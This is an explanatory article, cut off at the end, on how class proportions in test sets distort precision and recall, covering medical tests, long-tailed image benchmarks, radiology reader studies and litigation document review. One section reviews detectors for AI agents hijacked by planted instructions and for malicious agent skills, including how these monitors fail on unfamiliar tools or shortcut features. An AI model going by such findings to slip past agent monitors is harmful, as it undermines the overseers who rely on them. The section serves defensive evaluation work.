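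That can be enough to make a conversion inaccurate. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. If the error rates stayed the same, its precision at 5% prevalence would be 30%. If specificity instead rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence fell, specificity would be between 91.5% and 97.5%, and precision would be between 33% and 63%. The ordinary conversion would understate precision here, but it can overstate it when the new cases are harder.

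Performance can also differ between groups of patients in the same study. An exercise test for coronary artery disease had a ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, precision would be 65% in the first group and 30% in the second. A single pair of error rates for all patients would be wrong for both groups.

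### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail or payment services. Someone can hijack it by planting instructions in material it reads, and several research groups have built detectors that search its tool-call records for signs of hijacking. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

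Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors and one publicly released one on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The test set has 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. They calculated precision for an attack rate of 2%:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | False alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 188 |
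| Neural network on sequences of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 44 |
| Released monitor, run on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 217 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

On the test set, about 80% of the logistic regression's alerts are right. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody knows how often real agents are hijacked. At a rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right.

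The choice of harmless sessions has a similarly large effect. The test set contains 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flags 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, its precision is 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. Varying only the attack rate from about 1% to 3.2% would produce the same range. To estimate precision, a security team therefore needs to know its mix of ordinary and hard harmless sessions as well as its attack rate.

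The word-frequency model's perfect precision also results from the test data. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each kind of session, so the wording reveals the class. The token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the model to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The same kind of model trained on AgentDojo reached 0.996 there, so this type of model can do the task. The first model had learned to recognise features of AgentDrift that AgentDojo lacks.

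The released monitor was not trained on either data set, and it ranked AgentDojo sessions well, but its precision depended on which harmless sessions it was tested on. Run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

Unfamiliar tools can reverse the ranking of detectors. On AgentDrift, the neural network has an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for a simpler model that doesn't use tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the simpler model's AUROC stayed the same, but the neural network's fell to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A company that regularly gives its agents new tools could see a similar drop in performance even if the attack rate stayed the same. In their tests, training with some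 tool names hidden largely prevented the drop.

### Malware that changes over time

Malware-detection researchers encountered both problems earlier. Pendlebury and colleagues coined the term "spatial bias" for unrealistic class proportions and "temporal bias" for splits that ignore when apps appeared, for example by training on newer apps than those in the test set. Setting malware to 10% of the test apps removes spatial bias but not temporal bias, because next year's malware may differ from this year's even if its share stays at 10%.

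In a 2024 extension of their original study, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues reported that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when developers retrain them. The original study held the share of malware constant and left varying it over time to future work. Their software lets evaluators choose the test period, such as the next three months. Because performance can change over time, a precision figure should come with the test dates as well as the malware share.

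### A benchmark with three malicious items for each benign one

Agents can also install "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Some are malicious, so a detector that checks them before installation would be useful. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. This ratio reflects how they collected the data, although they describe it as natural. They left out about 44,000 distinct benign candidates because the evidence that they were harmless was too weak. Including them would have reduced the malicious share from 77% to about 14%.

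Even 14% is far higher than the share of malicious skills in public registries. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The true share may be higher, since the confirmed cases don't include any that the study missed.

Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on skills from three sources that they had kept out of training. The table shows the best of the three text models that they trained, followed by three ready-made scanners. The last two columns show what the same error rates would mean for 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious:

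| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 95.6% | 62.4% | 153 | about 62,000 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 40 | about 50,000 |
| Cisco scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 4 | about 1,100 |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% | 0 | about 550 |

The word-frequency model's flags are correct 70% of the time on the test set, where 61% of the skills are malicious. In a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, the model would raise about 400 false alarms for each correct one.

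The error rates depend on the sources. The word-frequency model's false-positive rate was 62.4% on held-out sources, but 9.4% when training and test skills came from the same sources. Of the three held-out sources, one supplies 728 of the 839 malicious test skills and no benign ones, while another supplies 455 of the 545 benign skills and only 21 malicious ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore measured largely on different collections, each with its own writing style. A detector could get some of these skills right or wrong because of that style rather than because of what the skills do.

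Wang and colleagues tested whether class imbalance was to blame by discarding malicious skills from the training and test sets until the classes were equal in each. The false-positive rate on skills from unfamiliar sources fell from 62.4% but remained high at 43.3%, while macro-F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.710. All of the improvement came from balancing the training data. The benign test skills were unchanged, so balancing the test set couldn't have affected the false-positive rate, and it would have lowered the original model's macro-F1 to about 0.64. The published scores also imply that recall fell to about 87%, so the model trained on balanced data flagged a smaller share of both malicious and benign skills.

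*MalSkills* (2026) ran its detector on 150,108 skills from real registries and flagged 620, of which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. That is a precision of 65% at realistic proportions. Nearly all of the skills are presumably benign, so the false-positive rate must be close to 220 in 150,000, or 0.15%, although the paper states that the rate can't be calculated because the number of true negatives is unknown. Recall is also unknown, since nobody reviewed the 149,488 skills that the detector didn't flag.

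Malicious skills from real registries have a long tail of their own, which limits their use as a test of recall. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 such skills, or 86%, followed a single pattern, and attributes this to a few large campaigns. A detector that recognised only that pattern would have a recall of 86% on the real skills and miss every other kind of attack. *MalSkillBench* therefore adds generated examples of the rarer kinds and reports results for the two groups separately. Results on the real skills indicate how well a detector would have coped with recent attacks, and results on the generated ones indicate how well it might cope if attackers change their methods.

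## When is a balanced or enriched test set the better choice?

Nobody knows how common new kinds of malicious skill will be, but a security team may still want to know whether a detector would recognise them. A balanced or enriched test set can be more useful than a natural one for questions like this.

### The case for equal classes

Researchers in long-tailed image recognition train on skewed data and test on sets with the same number of examples of each class. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* explains that rare classes, such as unusual medical findings or safety-critical failures, are often the important ones, and that a model can have high overall accuracy while failing on many of them.

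CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of a standard collection of small photographs, shows the problem. The number of training images in its 100 classes falls steadily from 500 in the largest to 5 in the smallest. The 35 classes with more than 100 images hold about 81% of the training data. A model that got every image in those classes right and every other image wrong would be 81% accurate on a test set with the same class proportions as the training data, but only 35% accurate on the usual test set, which has 100 images per class.

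*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* states the assumption behind this practice formally. If D is the distribution of the training data, D_bal that of the test data, x an image and y its class, then

D(x | y) = D_bal(x | y) for every class y,

and D_bal gives each of the C classes a share of 1/C. This is label shift with the new shares fixed at equality. It holds by construction for CIFAR-100-LT, whose makers discarded training images at random from a balanced collection.

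The assumption is less likely to hold for data collected in the wild. According to the same paper, the few images of a rare class often share a setting, so a model may learn to recognise speedboats by the sea behind them. If the test images share that setting too, a balanced test set won't reveal the mistake.

Besides overall accuracy, researchers usually report accuracy for three groups of classes, "many", "medium" and "few", with the usual thresholds at 100 and 20 training images per class. *OFBD* (2026) uses these groups with the original balanced CIFAR test sets. The groups show which classes account for an improvement. When *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation* added its method to an existing one on ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for common classes and 3.3 points for rare ones.

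They also show that rare classes aren't always the hardest. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, one model in the same paper correctly classified 74.1% of images in the "many" group and 81.5% in the "few" group.

### Comparing learning methods

A balanced test set suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps with rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline* froze most of a trained model and retrained only its last layer, on batches in which all classes were equally likely to appear. These are the results on CIFAR-100-LT:

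| Classes | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 61.9% | 57.2% |
| Medium | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Few | 19.9% | 25.1% |
| All, equally weighted | 40.7% | 41.1% |

The rare classes make up about 3% of the training images. On a test set with the same proportions, the gain of about five points on those classes would be hard to notice because it would add only about 0.15 points to overall accuracy.

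But the balanced result isn't enough to decide which model to use. If the "many" classes made up more than about 52% of cases in use, the original model would be more accurate, no matter how the remaining cases were split among the other classes. At the training proportions, the original model would be about 57% accurate and the retrained model about 54%. These estimates assume that each group's average accuracy stays the same.

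*VICAL* (2026) tests models on several class mixtures. The table shows the accuracy of two existing methods, RIDE and SADE, and of the paper's own method, all trained on CIFAR-100-LT. Each ratio is the size of the largest class in the test set relative to the smallest.

| Test set | RIDE | SADE | VICAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed like the training data, 50 to 1 | 63.0% | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| Skewed like the training data, 5 to 1 | 53.6% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
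| Equal classes | 48.0% | 49.4% | 59.7% |
| Skewed the opposite way, 50 to 1 | 29.2% | 35.0% | 43.6% |

SADE beats RIDE on a balanced test set but loses to it when the test set is skewed like the training data. VICAL beats both on every class mixture, so a balanced test set alone would have been enough to identify the best of the three.

A balanced test set can also hide the benefit of adapting a model to the class proportions where it will be used. BalPoE, another method in the comparison, scored 52.0% on the balanced test set whether or not it was given the test proportions. Giving it the proportions raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 70.3% on the test set with the 50-to-1 skew, and from 36.1% to 46.1% on the one with the opposite skew.

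Testing on several class mixtures makes sense when the future mixture is unknown. *GTAFL* (2026), a study of medical images, treats the test proportions as unknown and allows them to follow the training skew, be equal or reverse the skew. When the direction of the skew is known, the evaluator can add a test set that reflects it. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for optical-fibre sensors that detect disturbances, adds a long-tailed test because destructive events are much rarer than background disturbances. According to the paper, accuracy on balanced data is not enough to judge whether a system is ready for use.

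### Measuring recall on rare, costly classes

Evaluators need enough cases of a rare class to measure its recall. A test set of 10,000 images with CIFAR-100-LT's training proportions would contain about five images of the rarest class. If a model recognised one of them, the 95% Wilson interval for recall would run from 4% to 62%. The balanced test set has 100 images of that class, and if the model recognised 25 of them, the interval would run from 18% to 34%.

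The best argument for the balanced test set in LegalBench-BR is that it exposed near-total failure on administrative law. Similarly, the best argument for even sampling in LegalEvolver is that it tests more of the criminal code than a court's ordinary caseload would.

An enriched test set is enough if missing cases would do serious harm in only one class. A law firm that wants to measure recall on privileged e-mails can collect 500 of them and include far more than 500 others, since measuring a low false-positive rate can take many thousands of non-privileged e-mails.

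An average over equal classes would still count a missed e-mail about catering as heavily as one about a regulator's investigation, so the firm should check recall for e-mails about investigations separately.

### Exposing a habit of giving the common answer

Equal weighting helps show whether a model relies on the most common answer. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to decide whether generated statements in propositional logic are true for every assignment of truth values to their variables. One version answered immediately, while the other wrote out a proof first. The researchers trained both on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones.

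In one part of the data, 99.0% of the training statements were true but only 14.3% of the test statements were. The last row of the table applies the measured recalls to the training proportions.

| Measure | Immediate answer | Proof first |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on true statements | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Recall on false statements | 27.1% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on the test set, 14.3% true | 34.8% | 76.4% |
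| Balanced accuracy | 59.1% | 66.6% to 69.6% |
| Calculated accuracy if 99% were true | about 90% | about 60% |

The version that answered immediately had largely learned to output "true". Its accuracy looks worse than a coin toss on the test set, but would look excellent at the training proportions. Its balanced accuracy of 59.1% is only modestly above the 50% that a program would get by always answering "true".

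Balanced accuracy for the other version is a range because the model sometimes failed to reach an answer, and the saved results don't show which of the unanswered statements were true. Weighting true and false statements equally reduces its lead from about 42 points to between 7.5 and 10.5. Accuracy varied widely across the nine training runs of each version, so some of the remaining lead may be due to chance.

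Tong and colleagues calculated recall for each class on the existing test set and averaged the two, which gave the classes equal weight without a balanced test set. That works when each class has enough cases, but with only a handful of false statements, they would have had to generate more.

### Problems with no natural proportions

Generated problems like these have no deployment proportions to match. The share of true statements depends on the rules for generating them. One part of the data allows "and", "or" and "implies", while another allows only "implies". The second part can express everything the first can, yet among statements with short proofs, 35.6% are true in the first part and 99.0% in the second. Neither share is more natural, so equal classes are a reasonable convention.

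Data that were deliberately balanced can become unbalanced when they are filtered or split. Tong and colleagues generated the third part of their dataset so that exactly half of its statements were true. After they split it by proof length, 64.6% of the training statements and 38.7% of the test statements were true. Evaluators should therefore count the classes again after the last filter or split.

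This justification no longer applies once someone uses the model on statements from a real source. For example, if a teacher uses it to check students' answers, the relevant share is the share of correct answers in the class.

### Studies of human readers

Some evaluations measure how well doctors read scans with and without software. Suppose five in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease. A natural test set with 100 cancers would need 20,000 mammograms, and each radiologist might have to read all of them twice. A balanced set with the same number of cancers would need only 200 mammograms.

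*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study of this kind in Singapore. Judging from the published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, about half of the cases were cancers. With AI assistance, the sensitivity of senior resident radiologists rose from 55.4% to 64.1%, while specificity stayed at 96.7%. The 95% interval for the increase is 4.5 to 13 points, which is good evidence that the software helped these readers find cancers in the test set.

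The readers' accuracy rose by 4.3 points, but that gain depends on the high share of cancers in the study. If five in 1,000 women had cancer, the same change in sensitivity would raise accuracy by only 0.04 points. Among 10,000 women, the readers would find about four more of the 50 cancers. Precision also depends on the share of cancers. Consultants using the software had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 97%, so about 96% of their positive calls in the study were correct. In screening, with cancer in five of every 1,000 women, only about 11% would be correct.

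Human readers may also behave differently when cancers are common. A radiologist who has found cancer in half the mammograms so far may search harder, or call more doubtful cases positive, than they would in a clinic where almost all mammograms are normal. Sensitivity and specificity would then change with the proportion of cancers, and reweighting couldn't correct for that.

The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) contains recommendations for clinical studies of software that helps radiologists detect abnormalities, and includes an appendix on sources of bias in retrospective reader studies. According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the expectations for such software encourage enrichment, for example with challenging cases, as long as it doesn't bias the evaluation. Adding challenging cases needs particular care because it changes the kinds of cases within a class as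 well as their number.

The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* applies a stricter rule, excluding enriched data sets with more than 10% cancers unless the researchers reweighted the results to the prevalence in the population. The rule is sensible for comparing recall rates and precision in screening, but it would be too strict for a review concerned only with whether software helps radiologists recognise cancers.

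### A compromise between natural and equal shares

A benchmark can also raise the share of rare cases without making every class equal in size. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on writing the reasoning and decisions of Chinese court judgments. It uses a two-step formula to cover rare legal categories while keeping some of the natural distribution.

The first step raises each category's share P to a power τ between 0 and 1, then divides each result by their sum so that the new shares add up to 100%. Setting τ = 0.5 takes the square root of each share. If two categories have shares of 90% and 10%, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, and the new shares are 75% and 25%.

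The second step mixes these smoothed shares with the original ones:

final share = λ × original share + (1 − λ) × smoothed share.

An equal mix (λ = 0.5) gives shares of 82.5% and 17.5%. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.3, which gives 79.5% and 20.5%. Setting τ or λ to 1 leaves the original shares unchanged. With λ = 0, the shares approach equality as τ approaches zero.

The effect is larger with a long tail. Suppose the law firm applies these settings to its 20 subjects and chooses 1,000 test e-mails:

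| Subject | Natural | ChJGBench settings | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 500 | 302 | 50 |
| Second largest | 200 | 156 | 50 |
| Third largest | 120 | 111 | 50 |
| Each of the other 17 | about 11 | about 25 | 50 |

Each rare subject gets more than twice as many e-mails as in a natural test set, while the largest subject still gets about 300. This is useful if the firm wants to examine both common and rare subjects on a limited budget. But the overall score reflects neither the firm's actual mail nor an equal mixture of subjects, so the firm has to reweight it before using it to forecast performance.

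Hu and colleagues apply the formula separately to each year and to civil, criminal and administrative cases, then remove duplicates and documents that fail quality checks. The final shares may therefore differ from those the formula gives. Changing the mix of criminal charges can also change other proportions, such as the share of defendants who are repeat offenders. The benchmark scores repeat-offender identification with macro-F1, which depends on that share.

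The paper says that its scores are not evidence that a model is ready for use, and that published judgments may not represent unpublished ones. The sampling formula can give more weight to a rare category in the archive, but it can't add cases that the archive doesn't contain.

### When the archive has lost part of a class

Missing cases are a bigger problem when they differ from the recorded ones. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of small firms that disappear from records after going bankrupt, while surviving small firms remain. They call this localized minority imbalance because the records miss more of the rare class in some parts of the data than in others.

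Suppose there are 1,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and 100 of each go bankrupt. The archive contains every surviving firm and every large bankrupt one, but only 20 of the small bankrupt ones. The bankruptcy rate among small firms in the archive is therefore 20/920, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of large bankruptcies and 30% of small ones. Its true recall is (90 + 30)/200, or 60%, but its recall in the archive is (90 + 6)/120, or 80%. A natural test set from the archive reproduces this error, and so does a balanced one, because discarding surviving firms at random leaves the same mixture of large and small bankruptcies. Reweighting bankrupt and surviving firms doesn't correct it either.

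Hosseininasab and Shugan express the distortion in terms of odds:

odds in the archive = true odds × (chance of recording a rare case / chance of recording a common case).

In the example, the true odds of bankruptcy for a small firm are 100 to 900. The archive records all surviving firms but only 20% of small bankruptcies, so the odds in the archive are 20 to 900. The evaluator could correct for this by changing the class shares if the chance of recording a bankruptcy, divided by the chance of recording a survivor, were the same for every kind of firm. But this ratio is 20% for small firms and 100% for large ones. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that an evaluator with only the archive can't distinguish such differences in recording from real differences in risk.

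The evaluator needs outside information. Hosseininasab and Shugan suggest collecting targeted labels, using data from elsewhere, following up delayed outcomes or auditing how the records were collected. If an audit showed that the archive had kept only one in five small bankruptcies, the evaluator could count each of those cases five times and recover the true recall of 60%. Finding some of the missing firms would be better, since the 20 recorded firms may not resemble the 80 missing ones.

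The paper's experiments show how this can mislead a comparison. The researchers took nearly balanced data sets and deleted 95% of one class from the training data, mostly from particular regions. Compared with models trained on the original data, models trained on the damaged data did better in the well-recorded regions but worse on the intact test set as a whole. Tests on cases from the damaged data favoured methods that had adapted to the recording pattern.

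The deletions were simulated, so they don't show how common the problem is in real archives. The intact test sets were better because they included the kinds of cases that the deletions removed, not because their classes were nearly equal.

### What claim will the score support?

To choose a test set, an evaluator can write down the claim the score is meant to support and check whether it depends on how many flags will be right and how many wrong. A balanced test set suits a claim like "This training method improves recognition of rare classes", which doesn't depend on those numbers. "This software will save our lawyers time" does depend on them, because more false alarms mean less time saved.

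Some users start with a question about how well a classifier detects a class, then move to one that also depends on how common the class is. A firm may first ask whether the software can find 90% of privileged e-mails, which it can test well with an enriched set. If the software can, the firm will probably next ask how many e-mails its lawyers have to open. It then needs either a natural sample from the place of use or results converted to the proportions expected there.

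A balanced or enriched result should therefore come with:

- the number of test cases in each class and the class shares in the source
- the method of choosing cases within each class, including any preference for difficult ones
- the full confusion matrix, so that readers can reweight the errors
- the class proportions used to choose the threshold, and whether the model was adjusted to the test proportions.

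Evaluators should also report the prevalence beside any precision, F1 or accuracy score. For classifier A, they would write "precision 94.7% at 50% prevalence; calculated precision 15.4% at 1%".

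## How can enough rare cases be labelled without losing the real proportions?

Nobody knows which cases belong to a rare class until an expert has labelled them. At 1% prevalence, an evaluator who draws cases at random has to label about 10,000 to get 100 positives. If the classifier finds 90 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall still extends about six percentage points either way.

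Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of random labels needed to estimate a recall of R to within w is proportional to R(1 − R)/(w²π), where π is the prevalence. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many labels, and a class that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The number needed to estimate accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, so about 1,800 labels are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point, however rare the class. Estimating a recall of 90% that precisely takes about 3,500 positive cases, which at 1% prevalence means labelling about 350,000 random cases.

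### Document review in litigation

Lawyers face this problem when a court case obliges their client to hand over every relevant document. The client may have millions of documents, few of them relevant, and the other side will want evidence that the search found most of the relevant ones. According to Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant, that means labelling about 38,500. The figure of 385 allows for the worst case, a recall of 50%, where sampling error is largest. If recall is 90%, about 140 relevant documents are enough, but finding them still takes about 14,000 labels.

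Vendors of review software often quote much smaller samples. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" usually just means a random sample of 385 documents, and "±2%" a sample of 2,400. Those margins are correct for a share of all documents, such as prevalence, but recall depends only on the relevant ones. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 385 contains about four relevant documents. A sample of 2,400 contains about 24, so the margin for a recall of 80% is about 16 points. Grossman and Cormack accept that such samples may reveal a major failure, but deny that they can guarantee success.

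The intervals can be wide in practice. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's comparison of two review tools on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Recall was 64.4% (interval 52.3% to 75.3%) for a process built on an older machine-learning tool and 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) for a generative AI tool.

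Even these two figures aren't comparable, and labelling more documents wouldn't have fixed that. Junior lawyers had read the documents the older tool selected and rejected some of them, while everything the AI tool selected counted as found. When Cormack and Grossman left out the junior lawyers' decisions, the older tool's recall was 97.2% and the AI tool's was 88%.

### Sampling the discarded documents

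The elusion test requires less labelling. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of the documents discarded by the review that are relevant. The lawyers label a random sample of the discarded documents, and if five of 1,000 are relevant, they report an elusion of 0.5%.

Low elusion does not imply high recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a program that discards everything has an elusion of 1%, but its recall is zero. To estimate recall, the lawyers have to compare the number of relevant documents missed with the number found.

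Limiting the possible number of misses requires labels from the discarded documents too. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the flagged documents alone put no useful limit on that number, because they would look the same if every discarded document were relevant. If a random sample of n discarded documents contains no relevant ones, the upper 95% limit for elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no relevant documents in the sample, 299 labels are needed to rule out elusion above 1%, and 598 to rule out elusion above 0.5%.

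When a very large number of records are screened out, even a low upper limit on the miss rate can allow many misses. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of language-model benchmarks, checked 200 of the 980,323 records that its automatic screening had excluded and found none that belonged in the survey. The upper limit on the share wrongly excluded is 1.5%, or about 14,600 records. The paper warns that such sparse sampling doesn't prove the omissions negligible.

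Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that ruling out m or more misses among N documents takes a number of labels proportional to N/m no matter how the documents are sampled, even if each label helps to decide which document to label next. To rule out 100 or more misses among 98,000 discarded documents, a firm would have to label about 2,900 of them, chosen at random, and find none relevant.

These limits hold only if the firm settled on its software before looking at the audit labels. If it changes the software in response to the misses, it needs a fresh sample for the new version. A similar problem arises when review teams estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target, as many do. In a simple example from Lewis and colleagues, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, recall at the stopping point averages only about 45%.

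### Weighting two samples back to the collection

Suppose the firm's software flags 2,000 of 100,000 documents. The lawyers label one random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged documents. This method is called stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Documents labelled | 500 | 1,000 |
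| Relevant documents in the sample | 300 | 5 |
| Weight of each labelled document | 2,000 / 500 = 4 | 98,000 / 1,000 = 98 |
| Estimated relevant documents in the collection | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 5 × 98 = 490 |

The estimated recall is 1,200 / (1,200 + 490), or 71%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 300/305, or 98%.

Recall doesn't normally depend on class proportions, but the unweighted figure is badly wrong here because the lawyers chose documents by the software's output rather than by their true class. A relevant document had a one-in-four chance of selection if the software had flagged it, but only a one-in-98 chance if the software had missed it, so the sample contains far too few misses. The unweighted false-positive rate is also wrong, at 16.7% instead of 0.8%. Precision is 60% with or without weights, because every flagged document had the same chance of selection.

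The weights should be applied to the counts from each stratum, not to the scores. By definition, recall is 100% among flagged documents and zero among unflagged ones, so averaging the two by stratum size would give 2%, which is just the share of documents flagged. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which tests a text classifier on a rare topic, describes a weighted sum of the F1 scores from ten bands of predicted probability. That sum generally doesn't equal the F1 for the whole collection.

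Even the correct estimate is rough because it depends on five documents. Small counts are as much of a problem here as in Brabec and colleagues' work on false-positive rates. The 95% interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the software may have missed between 160 and 1,140 documents, which puts recall between 51% and 88%. A method from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also allows for sampling error in the flagged documents, and gives a recall of at least about 49% with 95% confidence.

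In their example, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An audit finds 100 relevant sentences among 500 flagged ones and none among 300 unflagged ones, so recall is at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have reduced that lower bound to about 79%.

Labelling errors can distort the estimate just as much. Each unflagged document in the firm's sample counts 98 times, so if a reviewer wrongly marked five more of them as relevant, the estimated recall would drop from 71% to 55%. Reviewers often disagree. In the data that Cormack and Grossman examined, the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers considered relevant. A second expert can quickly check the few unflagged documents marked relevant, but that won't reveal relevant documents that the reviewer marked as irrelevant.

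### Dividing the labels between strata

With its 1,500 labels, the firm can estimate recall to within about 18 points. A simple random sample of 1,500 documents would have been just as precise, since it would include about 25 relevant ones. The lawyers used a third of their labels on flagged documents, although nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

The standard rule for dividing a labelling budget is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of relevant documents:

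- flagged: 2,000 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 980
- not flagged: 98,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 6,910.

The firm would label about 190 flagged documents and 1,310 unflagged ones. This division gives the most precise estimate of an average, such as the overall share of relevant documents. For recall, which is a ratio, the firm would multiply each figure by the estimated number of relevant documents in the other stratum, then scale the results back to a total of 1,500. That gives about 80 flagged documents and 1,420 unflagged ones, and reduces the margin to about 16 points.

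Splitting the unflagged documents by the software's scores helps more. Suppose 8,000 of them have middling scores and 5% of those are relevant, while only 0.1% of the other 90,000 are. The best division of 1,500 labels is then about 120 for flagged documents, 525 for those with middling scores and 855 for those with low scores. The margin falls to about 10 points, and simple random sampling would need about 4,300 labels to match it. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* found a similar benefit in a simulation, where sampling 60 texts from each of the ten probability bands reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

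The margin of 10 points describes the average over many possible samples. In about four out of ten samples, the 855 low-scoring documents would include no relevant ones, and the firm would estimate that it had missed none there when it had missed 90. It should therefore report an exact upper limit for that stratum.

Some documents also cost more to label than others. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per label. If a flagged document takes four times as long to read as an unflagged one, and so costs four times as much to label, the firm should label half as many flagged documents, relative to unflagged ones, as it would if the costs were equal.

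To use these rules, the firm needs to know roughly how common relevant documents are in each stratum before labelling them. A small pilot sample can be misleading, because a pilot of 50 unflagged documents would include no relevant ones about three times in four. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more labels to the stratum that contains all the misses. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), a study of medical records, warns that these estimates are unstable early on and that a stratum can end up with no labels in a later round.

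Morikawa and colleagues found that relying on a sparse pilot could make the error more than ten times as large. Their method keeps a wide range of plausible standard deviations for any stratum with few labels. Before choosing each new case, it draws a value at random from every stratum's range, so it continues to sample strata whose standard deviations are still uncertain. On a collection of online comments, the method's mean squared error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers of labels per stratum. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum number of labels for every stratum.

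### A known chance of selection for every document

A document's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. If some documents have no chance of selection, the estimate covers only the rest. For example, a firm may run a keyword search first and give its software only the documents that match. If the search keeps 70% of the relevant documents and the software finds 80% of those, overall recall is 56%. A sample drawn only from the matching documents would give an estimate of 80%. Grossman and Cormack add a final manual review that keeps 75% of the relevant documents the software found, which reduces recall to 42%.

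Weighting also requires knowing each case's chance of selection. Interesting examples that lawyers happen to remember may help expose weaknesses, but their chance of selection is unknown, so they can't be weighted and belong in a separate test set.

The strata can be crude. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, then samples at random within each group. If the stated confidence is uninformative, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) forms strata from automatic scores and fixes the number of labels for each stratum before anyone sees the human judgements.

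### Letting earlier labels guide later ones

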